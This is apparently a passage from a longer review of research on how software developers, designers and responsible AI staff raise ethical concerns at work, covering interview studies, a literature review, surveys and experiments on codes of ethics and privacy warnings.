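Some developers do see a harm as their responsibility and object to it. The company's response depends a lot on what they object to. It may welcome a report of a dangerous bug, but an engineer who objects to the company's main business may find nobody to raise the concern with.

Most of the detail comes from Widder and colleagues, whose interviewees included the flood-insurance engineer. They asked software engineers whether they had ever had any ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, whereas other researchers had often asked about a single principle, such as fairness. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered. They had been coding for 17 years on average, and 102 of them lived in North America or Europe. The researchers then interviewed 21 of them, for 41 minutes on average, and went through the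 events in order.

Few of the interviewees worked for famous companies, and only one worked for a large technology company at the time. They wrote software for banks, builders, farms, insurers and public bodies. This matters because someone at a 15-person firm probably has no responsible AI team to consult, and may be the only person there who has the concern.

### What worried them

Seventeen people wrote about military uses, the most common concern. Another 14 wrote about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Five of the military cases involved navigation software for autonomous drones. One privacy case was a sign-up form that stored what people typed before they submitted it. In advertising, one developer had built a page that hurried shoppers by falsely telling them stock had almost run out. One of the surveillance systems monitored how well supermarket shelf-stackers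 kept to their tasks.

These four kinds cover at most 55 of the 115 answers. Among the rest, four people wrote about the environment, three about software putting people out of work, three about inequality, and others about topics ranging from gambling-like products to inaccessible design. The respondents were volunteers, so the counts don't show which harms are most common in the industry, and the answers predate ChatGPT.

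### Why bigger objections are harder to resolve

Widder and colleagues also sorted the concerns by how much of the organisation's plans they questioned. They ranged from concerns about bugs to concerns about the organisation's reason for existing.

| Object of the concern | Example | What would resolve it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug | A fault in simulations of lifting cranes | Correcting it | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
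| A feature | An app that tracks workers through their own phones | Turning tracking off away from the building site | The manager shared the concern but said the change was too much work |
| A whole product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | Dropping the project or changing its purpose | The consultant left, and doubted that the others could deploy the model |
| The company's reason for existing | Payday lending | Closing the business | The interviewee saw no way to raise it |

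The employer has to give up more with each row. Fixing a bug gives the company the product it already wanted. A feature exists because a manager or client asked for it, so an engineer who objects is telling them they are wrong. A product brings in money, and changing the code won't help if the product's purpose is harmful. The interviewee at the payday lender worked on preventing fraud and had no objection to that work. He objected to the loans, and he expected that the founders would let him leave if he threatened to quit over them.

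The pattern is plausible, but Widder and colleagues do not count how many concerns of each size ended well. Some small requests failed too. A developer of virtual reality software suggested letting users choose their skin colour and operate the program with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it.

The potential loss to the company explains these cases at least as well as the size of the objection does. A series of well-publicised crane accidents had made everyone in that business nervous, so a wrong simulation was a problem for the company as well as the public. If a user with one hand can't operate the program, the company loses one sale at most.

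### The flood-insurance engineer

The client in the flood-insurance case wanted software that rounded down GPS coordinates. Rounding a latitude down to two decimal places, for example, can move a house on the map by up to 1.1 kilometres, enough to put it on the wrong side of a boundary.

He had lost belongings in a flood himself, so he knew what the cover was worth. He proposed that the software answer "maybe", instead of yes or no, when a property was right on the boundary, and that someone then check it. This left the client's rules about who qualified unchanged.

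The client cut him off, and his manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him. By the time he resigned, his parents had promised to keep him from becoming homeless.

He told the interviewers that raising concerns with a client had been among the most terrifying moments of his life. Having his concerns dismissed left him anxious and depressed. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so that it would be easier to leave if asked to do something unethical. He quit more than one job over such requests, and was once so upset that he vomited in the car park before work.

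The same engineer reported the crane fault. He was presumably about as observant and articulate in both cases, so the different outcomes probably had more to do with the people he was talking to. Training him to notice harms would have changed nothing, since he had already noticed the harm and worked out a remedy. But this is only his account, and the client might say that checking borderline properties by hand was expensive, or that there were too few of them to matter.

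### From a technical fix to a resignation

A technical fix like the "maybe" answer is easiest for the engineer because it looks like ordinary work, but a manager still has to approve the time. The engineer who objected to tracking workers on their own phones proposed turning tracking off outside a virtual fence around the building site. His manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the work.

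Engineers can also argue in terms of profit or feasibility. One machine learning researcher worried that a project to identify people in pictures by their faces would end up being used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team had too few people for this and suggested verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. They agreed, so he got the change without having to win an argument about surveillance. But the company may take up identification again once it has hired more staff.

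An engineer in the humanitarian sector argued from principle instead. He thought that a job-matching application did too little to vet employers, and quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior managers. After he raised an ethical concern, a director told him that the aid sector was small and his career in it was more or less over. Two cases are too few to show that arguments about resources work better than arguments about ethics, but the interviewee from the payday lender also had that impression, and said that "ethics wins" were really about marketing.

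Some people only pretended to cooperate. One deliberately built a poor tool for getting past spam filters, and another pretended to finish a task. Widder and colleagues found that people did this when they felt powerless, often while looking for another job. Pretending may be safer than openly refusing if nobody finds out. But the manager never hears the objection, so nobody can answer it, learn from it, or correct the engineer if the engineer is wrong about the harm.

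Asking for reassignment is more honest and affects the project less. One respondent who moved to other work said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." The move was easier because the respondent was senior and had many other projects to choose from. Another respondent's employer let anyone decline military work, so people didn't have to justify themselves each time. A small consultancy with one big client is less able to let staff decline work.

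An ultimatum puts the engineer's job at risk, but it can work. One interviewee thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he was not going to do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. This is the clearest success among the confrontations. The employer again had its own reasons to listen, since a hospital supplier has a lot to lose if patients die.

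Resignation was usually the last resort, and its effect depended on whether the company could find a replacement. The engineer who proposed the virtual fence resigned after his manager rejected the idea, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. He thought a departure can make a consultancy look unable to manage the work. The consultant on the debt model had been the only person with serious software skills. Another respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept and do the job badly.

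Many people found it easier to turn down a job than to leave one, but even turning down jobs is hard for people with specialised skills. A developer of war-fighting simulations wanted to leave the field but found that his experience mainly attracted other companies in it.

### Affording to object and being able to win

Respondents said that savings, low debts and having no dependents made it easier to act. One interviewee had inherited life insurance money when his father died and no longer needed the salary. Others needed their jobs to support their families while prices were high. An interviewee said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas who lose a job take whatever work is available. He would only leave a job himself if he had another lined up.

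Money and visas mostly affect whether an engineer can risk objecting, and have much less effect on whether the objection succeeds. The flood-insurance engineer could leave because his parents would help him, but their help gave him no influence over the client. The engineers who changed something were hard to replace or had found an argument that suited the employer. Widder and colleagues use "power" for both the ability to object and the ability to change the outcome, which makes it easy to overlook that savings could lead to more resignations without improving the software.

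Joint action might give engineers more influence. One interviewee thought managers would pause a project if they stood to lose a large group of employees over it. But hardly anyone in the study had tried to organise colleagues, and one who had done some union organising did so alone. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who organise tech workers, found that most campaigns put pay and job security first, especially when workers in less secure jobs led them. Many organisers still thought ethical responsibility was part of the same struggle.

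The workplace also affected whether people spoke up, in ways that are harder to predict. Trust and easy access to executives helped people speak, and hostile or authoritarian managers discouraged them. But some respondents found it harder to object because the boss was friendly or the owner had tried to bond with them, which can make an objection feel like a personal slight. The researcher who steered his team away from face identification said working remotely had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

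Several interviewees blamed incentives more than individual managers. One had worked for a company that sold user data to advertisers when it was desperate for revenue. Consultants said they had to please clients to win the next contract. Some interviewees at public bodies found it easier to put the public first, but working outside business did not remove the pressure. The humanitarian engineer said his project's goals largely reflected donors' wish to keep refugees in the Middle East and out of Europe.

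Objecting could also damage people's health. After one failed attempt, an interviewee spent weeks in bed with serious depression and could not face work email. Another felt like an outcast as the only person in the office with the concern. Finding colleagues who shared a concern helped, and one interviewee used the staff directory to start reading and discussion groups. An employer that treats an objector badly may also miss later warnings, because people like the flood-insurance engineer become less willing to get involved again.

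### Who is missing from these accounts

Widder and colleagues advertised for people with ethical concerns, so anyone who had never noticed a harm had no reason to reply. Engineers whose managers settled their concerns quickly may also have stayed away, because they remember fixing a bug rather than having an ethical concern. That could be one reason these accounts are much gloomier than the responses to Miller and Coldicutt's survey, in which most people who reported a concern were satisfied with the outcome.

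Respondents also described events from memory, sometimes years later, when they knew how things had turned out. They may have made their objections sound clearer than they were at the time. The questions were in English, and only nine respondents lived in Asia, South America or Africa. The managers and clients did not get to give their side. Some may have had good reasons for saying no, or known that the engineer had misjudged the harm.

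The hiring market has weakened since the survey. The flood-insurance engineer said that even in the 2008 financial crash, every developer he knew still had work. He concluded that because developers have this security, they have a duty to be "sticks in the mud about ethics". He was speaking in the summer of 2022, before the large technology companies' mass layoffs of the following winter. Students now seem less sure of their prospects. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they mildly agreed (4.54 on a seven-point scale) that AI made them anxious about their careers and could displace their roles. The score measures worry rather than hiring, but if jobs are harder to find, the engineers of 2022 may have had more power than their successors.

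### Designers who resist quietly

Between mid-2018 and mid-2019, Wong interviewed 12 user experience (UX) professionals for *Values by Design Imaginaries* (2020). UX professionals study how people use products and design what users see. Wong looked for people who already thought about the social effects of their work, and most of those interviewed worked for established technology companies. Wong calls what they did "soft resistance", meaning that they tried to change the company from within while appearing to carry on with business as usual.

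One of them, under the pseudonym Britney, researched business software that some people had to use for 90% of their working day. She cared whether it made their lives miserable, but she talked to product managers about bad press and loss of trust because she didn't think the workers' welfare would motivate them. Laura, at an educational technology company, wanted to include students from Native American tribal colleges in her research. When a marketing colleague said there were too few of them to justify the expense, she considered counting them among rural students, a group large enough to make a business case. She also used developers' bug-tracking software to list problems the company had put off, so that she could bring them up again.

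Genevieve, a product designer, worked on a dashboard that let managers monitor staff. Her team explored whether it could also show that people who take breaks perform better. She thought about proposing features that would help workers unionise and describing them as tools for team collaboration, though she had not done so.

In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021), Wong grouped these tactics by their goals: making room for UX expertise, making values visible to colleagues, and changing how the organisation works. These tactics are better than secretly building a bad product, because colleagues can at least see the proposal and reject it, even if they do not know the motive. But an argument from reputation only works when the harm could embarrass the company, so it does not help people whom nobody will write about.

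It is also hard for workers to tell whether they are being patient or giving in. Cecilia, a user researcher, was uneasy about software that would let employers track employees by GPS. She kept mentioning her concern but never formally recommended a change, such as telling employees when tracking was on, and she later wondered whether she should have pushed harder. The engineer with the virtual fence had pushed harder about a similar feature by proposing a specific design, but his manager still refused. Pushing harder might not have helped Cecilia, and she could have lost the goodwill she was relying on.

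Francine, an accessibility engineer at a business software company, objected openly after learning that a client was involved in harming migrant families at the US-Mexico border. The client wanted help making its installation of the software accessible to disabled people. Francine and a colleague drafted a letter saying that the work violated their personal values, which seemed the safest way to put it. Some colleagues replied that refusing could harm the client's disabled employees. A senior executive in effect told her to do her job, and worried about what would happen if anyone could stop work because of their personal values.

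The company then hired an outside contractor to do it. Francine was relieved that she did not have to help the client, but she had also wanted the company to discuss human rights, and it never did. The executive had a point that a company can't let every employee veto its customers, but managers could have debated whether to keep this client without giving anyone a veto. Instead, they treated the matter as one of personal conscience, which the letter had made easy, so they only had to find someone else willing to do the work.

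Quiet tactics may protect people who would otherwise suffer for speaking up. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) suggests that it is sometimes better not to make values and ethics work more visible, because visibility can make it harder for people to continue. But keeping the work less visible makes it hard to find out whether it succeeds. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) recommends that designers coordinate small acts of resistance so that they have a greater combined effect, but concedes that larger changes may have to come from people higher up in the organization.

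### Concerns that never come up

Interviews about objections miss the ones that people decide not to make. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) looked for these by studying 16 people in three company teams and one activist group. Each team played a card game in which players imagine how a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, could go wrong. All but one of the players then gave an individual interview comparing the game with how their team normally discussed AI ethics.

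Participants said that people at work ruled many subjects "out of scope", which means that the team can't or won't act on a concern, not that the concern is wrong. One participant described colleagues who ignored the climate effects of large language models because the company had told them to use the models. Engineers sometimes dismissed a harm as an "edge case" that would never happen. After hearing that she was too negative, one woman had started saving her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. Another participant was willing to talk during the game about surveillance software on company laptops, but not in front of managers.

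One team played with its manager present, and its members said they did not censor themselves. Their job was to give ethical guidance on the company's products, so frank criticism was part of the work. They may also have been careful when talking to researchers about their manager, although the interviews were individual.

The findings fit the earlier ones and suggest that the earlier study may understate the problem, because the engineers it surveyed in 2022 at least knew they had a concern and could describe it. But the two studies share several researchers, including David Gray Widder, and both samples are small or self-selected, so this is not independent confirmation.

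Other researchers have heard similar accounts. The nine AI practitioners Malone-Gawu interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) described weak enforcement of ethical standards and having to justify work on fairness against deadlines and budgets. In *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026), people who make data visualisations described clients who did not want to be challenged and said they could lose a job by refusing. One advised offering a solution along with the problem, which is sensible, although the flood-insurance engineer had done that.

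### People whose job is to object

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) found that companies' AI ethics professionals sometimes had enough power to introduce new practices that changed products. They too had to present their aims in business-friendly terms, and the paper warns against relying on them without strong regulation. This only partly contradicts Widder and colleagues, because companies hire ethics specialists to raise objections, whereas a consultant who objects delays work that a client has ordered.

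A formal role helps only as long as the company supports it. At Francine's company, the accessibility team used to review every release and could block one until the designers made it usable for disabled people. Some designers resented this and called the team the "accessibility police". The company eventually took away the team's power to block releases and left it to advise and teach. Wong attributes this to the team's failure to come across as helpful. Tact might have helped the team keep that power longer, but a team that can block a release will annoy the people who want to ship it, even if it is tactful.

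## What researchers see inside companies, and whether attitudes change practice

Most of the engineers and designers in these interviews already had a concern and described what happened when they raised it. What a company builds also depends on colleagues who have no such concern and on the work it rewards. Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies covers both.

### What has improved

Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched databases in computer science and other fields. They followed citations to and from each paper until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies that used interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods to gather evidence from people working on AI in industry. They stopped collecting papers in August 2025.

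Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have published papers of the kind they reviewed. The review is unflattering to companies, so the Microsoft connection doesn't seem to have softened it much. A more likely problem is that the authors started from their own knowledge of the field and probably share its assumptions, such as that companies should do more of this work.

Researchers have found that tech workers are more aware of ethical issues than they used to be. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked about it, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people outside responsible AI roles could usually explain why these issues mattered. The developers Vaast interviewed again in 2023 also thought their field was taking ethics more seriously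 than before.

Companies have also created dedicated jobs, such as AI ethics specialist and AI policy analyst. Fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, used to depend on a public scandal or a persistent colleague. In one early study, this testing began with "water cooler conversations". Studies published since 2023 more often describe established procedures, and some teams now look for bias while they are still deciding what problem the system should solve. Documentation has become more regular, and some companies count it in staff performance evaluations.

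Some of this improvement may reflect whom researchers interviewed. Once companies had fairness specialists, researchers could interview them, and specialists naturally describe more testing than ordinary developers do. The review's evidence that testing is established includes a study of such specialists.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), which came out after the review's cut-off, found much less testing. Of its 26 participants, 11 reported using no fairness techniques, and only three reported explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on standard performance metrics instead, which can hide poor results for a minority. If a system is right 96% of the time for most users but only 76% of the time for a minority that makes up a tenth of all users, it is still right 94% of the time overall. The participants included people in Asia and Africa,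 whom earlier studies mostly left out, so practice may have improved less there than in the United States and Europe.

### Awareness, knowledge and attitude

Deng and colleagues distinguish between awareness, knowledge and attitude, any of which a developer could mean by saying that fairness matters. Awareness means recognising that fairness issues exist, are important and concern the organisation, whether or not they are part of one's own job. Knowledge means having the skills and training to deal with them. Attitude is how much practitioners and organisations value responsible AI compared with competing priorities, such as fast product releases or model accuracy.

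A team can become more aware of a problem and still not change its product, because it doesn't know what to do. For example, a data scientist who has heard that hiring filters can discriminate against women might delete applicants' sex from the data. But the filter that gave applicants with an employment gap three points fewer would still do so, and the team would now find it harder to see that women were losing out. In a 2022 study covered by the review, practitioners made this mistake when they tried to remove bias by deleting features such as sex. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

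More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even staff assigned to responsible AI work often lack the expertise to do it well. Generative AI has made this worse. Because it can write almost anything, it isn't obvious which outputs to check or which groups to compare.

A team may also know what to do but have other priorities. The review's definition of attitude is awkward here because it covers both people and organisations. A data scientist may put fairness ahead of speed while the company, which sets the release date, puts speed first. Workers' attitudes could therefore improve for years with little effect on the product.

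### Why the work loses out

The review's most common finding is that organisations don't support this work enough. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. The same number report a lack of expertise, so at least half of the papers must report both problems.

Companies tend to assign engineers to building models first, which leaves few to test the models for bias or make their results easier to explain. Responsible AI teams are also short of designers, policy staff and people who work with users. They usually have to work within the product team's schedule and budget, so they may have time only for a superficial check. Senior managers often resist a proper check if it would cost money or delay the launch. Some practitioners then move to work with better resources, while others take on tasks beyond their role and burn out.

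Start-ups find it harder still, because a company that could run out of money in a few months has little time for a bias test, even if its staff recognise that one is needed. This fits Miklian and Hoelscher's finding that developers at small start-ups were more likely to think their product did harm.

The number of papers doesn't show how many companies behave this way. Interviewers often ask about obstacles, and lack of support is an easy one to name. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), based on interviews with technical staff working on recommender systems at seven well-known companies, claims only that the problems it describes exist. It also says that the people who agreed to talk probably cared more about fairness than their colleagues did.

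Even so, the complaint about priorities appears in studies from 2019 to 2025, while awareness was growing. If lack of awareness were the main obstacle, the complaint should have become less common. The review has no year-by-year count, so the complaint may have become somewhat less common, but it has not gone away.

### What advocates risk

Companies pass their priorities on to workers through performance reviews and promotions. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people doing responsible AI work at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did this work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Employers most commonly judged the interviewees on work that generated revenue, and many volunteers had trouble explaining their responsible AI work in performance reviews.

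Some employees volunteered to investigate possible bias in models that their company was about to deploy, occasionally at risk to their careers. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after seeing the results of this unpaid work. This is some of the best evidence that workers' concern can change an organisation.

Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the media. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several interviewees said colleagues listened to them because they were senior. One data scientist who volunteered with the responsible AI team had seen ethical concerns, but more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny.

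People with official ethics roles faced these problems too. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They found that product teams were generally receptive to responsible AI, but difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

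Metrics also caused trouble. James was an intern at a company that made money by keeping people engaged with its platform. His team was supposed to measure the benefits of making the product more responsible by slowing some of that engagement. To persuade the company, the team had to show that doing nothing would cost more money than slowing engagement. James never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before, so any uncertainty about the harm favoured the existing product.

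James also had three bosses during his three-month internship because the company kept reorganising its teams. Reorganisation is especially bad for people who have no authority and depend on managers they have won over.

Their lack of authority also made the work risky. Dave, who had started AI ethics work at a previous company, left because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle, with no protection, if a problem came up around a launch. Many participants said such risks were greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a woman of colour, said these were also the people most invested in the work, because they had experienced discrimination themselves.

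These are mainly the advocates' own accounts, and someone whose advice was ignored may underrate the company's reasons. Ali and colleagues also looked for other views. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was "well-managed" and such issues rarely surfaced, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to generalise from, but if product managers elsewhere are similar, many of the people who decide what to release don't know whom they could ask about these issues.

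### Staff who see nothing to discuss

Volunteers for studies of responsible AI (RAI) tend to be interested in it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to study people who are not. They call already motivated people "champions" and the rest "non-champions". Three of the researchers also worked on the review, so the two works are not fully independent.

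The researchers began inside one technology organisation that wanted help introducing responsible AI processes. Between April and November 2023 they watched 15 meetings and working sessions, totalling about 22 hours, and interviewed five members of staff. The organisation didn't allow recording, so they relied on notes.

The organisation already had a committed governance team that wrote templates, ran training and coached people individually, but the team achieved very little. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings the governance team attended. A data scientist filling in a design template completed only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its assessment forms after doing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied.

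After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist directly about possible concerns. The data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". That may have been correct, but the data scientist hadn't stopped to think about it. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people had learned from news coverage to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so they dismissed it when a project involved neither and overlooked risks to privacy or safety. The researchers did not test this explanation.

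They then designed a tool to get such people's attention. Practitioners describe their own AI system, and a language model writes short stories about how it could hurt someone. The model first lists people the system might affect, including some a developer would probably overlook, and combines them with different kinds of harm. After writing the stories, it revises them to make them less predictable and selects the most severe. Nahar and colleagues call these "sticky stories" because they are meant to be memorable.

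In one story, software schedules lift repairs. Only one employee, David, uses the accessible lift, so the software learns to keep postponing its maintenance, and the lift eventually breaks down with him inside. The software discriminates against David without any data about disability.

To test the stories, the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI, though five of the 29 participants were still champions. Each participant looked for possible harms from a project of their own, using questions from Microsoft's impact assessment template. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to see either sticky stories or ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

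| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People who saw sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who saw ordinary ones, and found over four times as many new categories of harm. One participant, who worked on code generation, at first listed no harms and said they didn't really believe in responsible AI. After reading the stories, the participant called one very implausible but agreed that the system might work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

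Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the kind of story matters. It is weaker evidence that they became better at finding real harms, because the stories themselves suggested harms and some were melodramatic. The researchers used a language model to rate a separate set of stories, and it classified 89% of the sticky ones as relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. Discussing far-fetched harms leaves a team less time to discuss likely ones.

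Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had seen ordinary stories described a concrete change to a project. Nobody inspected the projects, and people who had changed something had more reason to reply.

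The experiment supports the theory that some workers don't notice harms, and it suggests that a prompt about their own system can help them notice within an hour. But the participants only had to list harms. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed ran into trouble when addressing harms meant delaying a launch or arguing with a manager.

### Whom companies consult

A team could also learn about harms from the people who would suffer them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice on doing this with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 non-commercial organisations, including governments and international bodies. Twenty-six of these organisations recommended involving outsiders to give them more power over decisions about AI.

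The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking most of the questions about one specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Companies mainly consulted the people who mattered to them commercially. While 58% of respondents had involved typical users, only 11% had involved people who were affected by the system without using it, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it, so the public was involved in at most about one in seven of the systems that affected it. In the hiring example, the vendor would consult recruiters but not the applicants its filter rejected.

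Respondents were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. Only about five respondents had involved the public, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. But it would probably have shown a strong tendency to consult the people most at risk.

Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, and by that stage the company has usually settled what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees described choosing a system's purpose with the people who would use it or be affected by it. Managers or clients set the purpose, as they did for the care robot in Gogoll and colleagues' example.

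Practitioners who learned about a harm could still find it hard to get a response. One interviewee identified significant risks to a vulnerable group but found that management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Nearly half of the interviewees said the hard part was persuading colleagues to act on what they had learned.

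Kallina and colleagues recruited most respondents through a paid online platform and told them what the survey was about, so it may have attracted people who already favoured consultation, and typical practice could be worse. But the researchers deliberately left out guidance written by companies, and it isn't surprising that businesses fall short of what campaigners and governments recommend. Consulting everyone a system might affect is rarely feasible, so the guidance would be more useful if it helped companies choose whom to consult.

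### When concern changes a design

A concern seems most likely to change a design when someone raises it early, when a person with authority has to respond, and when the company has its own reasons to act. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Participants in Ali and colleagues' study had good experiences when teams consulted them while still working out an idea. At that stage, their advice could shape the product, but once a team had trained the model, acting on the same advice meant a delay. A few participants worked at companies that had made early review compulsory. Each project began with an impact assessment, and a committee had to approve any use that the assessment identified as sensitive. The participants usually liked this system, partly because it caught problems that untrained staff would have missed. It also means that no one has to volunteer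 to hold up a launch.

Compulsory forms are not enough. In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, staff completed the minimum when their managers asked them to. A form is probably more useful when someone who understands the risks reads it and can send the project back. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups wanted to go further and give individuals and committees a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, and no company in the study had tested the idea. The accessibility team that Wong described could block releases until its company took that power away.

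Changing what counts as success might work better than asking people to ignore it. Dave was told early on that everything would change if the chief executive made one of the company's main metrics about ethics or fairness. Documentation offers some support for this. Although it was laborious, practitioners kept at it when it became one of their performance targets. But documents are easier to count than harms avoided, and a badly chosen fairness metric could encourage people to improve the number and neglect everything else.

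Laws give companies their own reason to act, and customers can too. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, privacy was the main issue developers raised before 2022, because European and Californian law already covered it. European practitioners were also more aware of responsible AI, and often said they had learned about it through regulation. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 28% of respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for consulting people, and those respondents ranked this reason second in importance. In two of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

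Companies can also satisfy a law without changing their practices. Deng and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman showing that, after anti-discrimination laws passed, American employers set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment of workers had not changed. The review suggests the same may be starting to happen with responsible AI committees and documents.

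Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people told researchers. Only three of the 161 papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it as they go. The team that filled in its forms afterwards could have truthfully said in a survey that it completed responsible AI assessments. Nahar and colleagues found out when the forms were filled in because they had spent time there, though even they saw meetings rather than daily development.

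To show that a worker's concern or a review changed a product, researchers would need to compare the design before and after, and preferably with similar projects that had no review. They would also need to know whether the change reduced the harm. Companies have many of the records needed for this, but outsiders seldom see them. Deng and colleagues call for longer studies by researchers working inside companies, particularly those building the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the research they reviewed concerns older predictive systems, and they think it is unclear how much of it applies to these companies.

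## Experiments with software developers

Surveys and interviews can show that developers who act on a concern differ from those who don't, but it is hard to tell from them why some act and others don't. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who sees a warning, a code of ethics or a different version of a task. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so if their decisions differ by more than chance would explain, what they were shown caused the difference. Such experiments are rare. Deng and colleagues found two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed.

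### A code of ethics and 11 dilemmas

The ACM says its code of ethics is meant to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen group of 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the company's backbone was strong ethical standards.

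Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of which came from questions developers had posted online. They could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. In one dilemma, the developer could either download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home or stay late at the office. In both groups, 84% of the professionals chose to stay late. So few people chose the risky option that the code had little room to improve the result.

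Another dilemma, based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, was whether to write software to cheat a test. Going by the published counts, 43% of the professionals who saw the code of ethics would write it, compared with 38% of those who didn't. With shares this large, the code of ethics could have reduced the number willing to cheat, but there is no sign that it did. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals.

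The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. For the professionals' answers about cheating the test:

difference = 0.429 − 0.375 ≈ 0.05

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.429 × 0.571 / 49 + 0.375 × 0.625 / 56) ≈ 0.19

The code could therefore have reduced willingness to cheat by as much as 13 percentage points or increased it by as much as 24. A reduction of 30 points is very unlikely, but one of 10 points is possible and would be well worth having, since showing people the code costs almost nothing. In a dilemma about collecting user data, people who saw the code were less likely to choose the first option in both samples (28% compared with 44% of students, and 31% compared with 39% of professionals). Gaps like these can easily arise by chance among 11 dilemmas, but a much larger study might find that this one is real.

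The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. It did not test whether a code helps an engineer argue with a manager, because no manager was involved. In an announcement from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill cautiously said that they "were unable to find any effect".

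The researchers did find a difference between students who recognised the Volkswagen story and the rest. None of the 19 who recognised it said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to notorious cases might influence developers. It might, but the researchers had not randomly assigned students to know the story, and those who knew it may already have been more interested in ethics.

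### Naming the harm at the moment of choice

A warning about a specific decision had a much clearer effect. In *Deciding on Personalized Ads*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) asked 400 people with app development experience to imagine that they part-owned a company with two new apps, a game and a personal finance manager. For each app, participants chose whether an advertising network would show ads based on users' personal data. The researchers randomly varied how the network's settings page described the options.

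| What the descriptions emphasised | Chose non-personalised ads |
|---|---|
| Higher or lower revenue | 25% |
| Nothing beyond the type of ad | 31% |
| A label that users would see in the app store | 39% |
| Higher revenue or higher user privacy | 45% |
| Unrestricted or restricted data processing | 51% |
| Lower or higher user privacy | 69% |

Only the last two descriptions produced a statistically significant difference from the neutral one. With the privacy wording, the share of participants choosing non-personalised ads rose from 31% to 69%, a little more than double. Tahaei and colleagues report that these participants were 11 times more likely to choose them, but that figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model.

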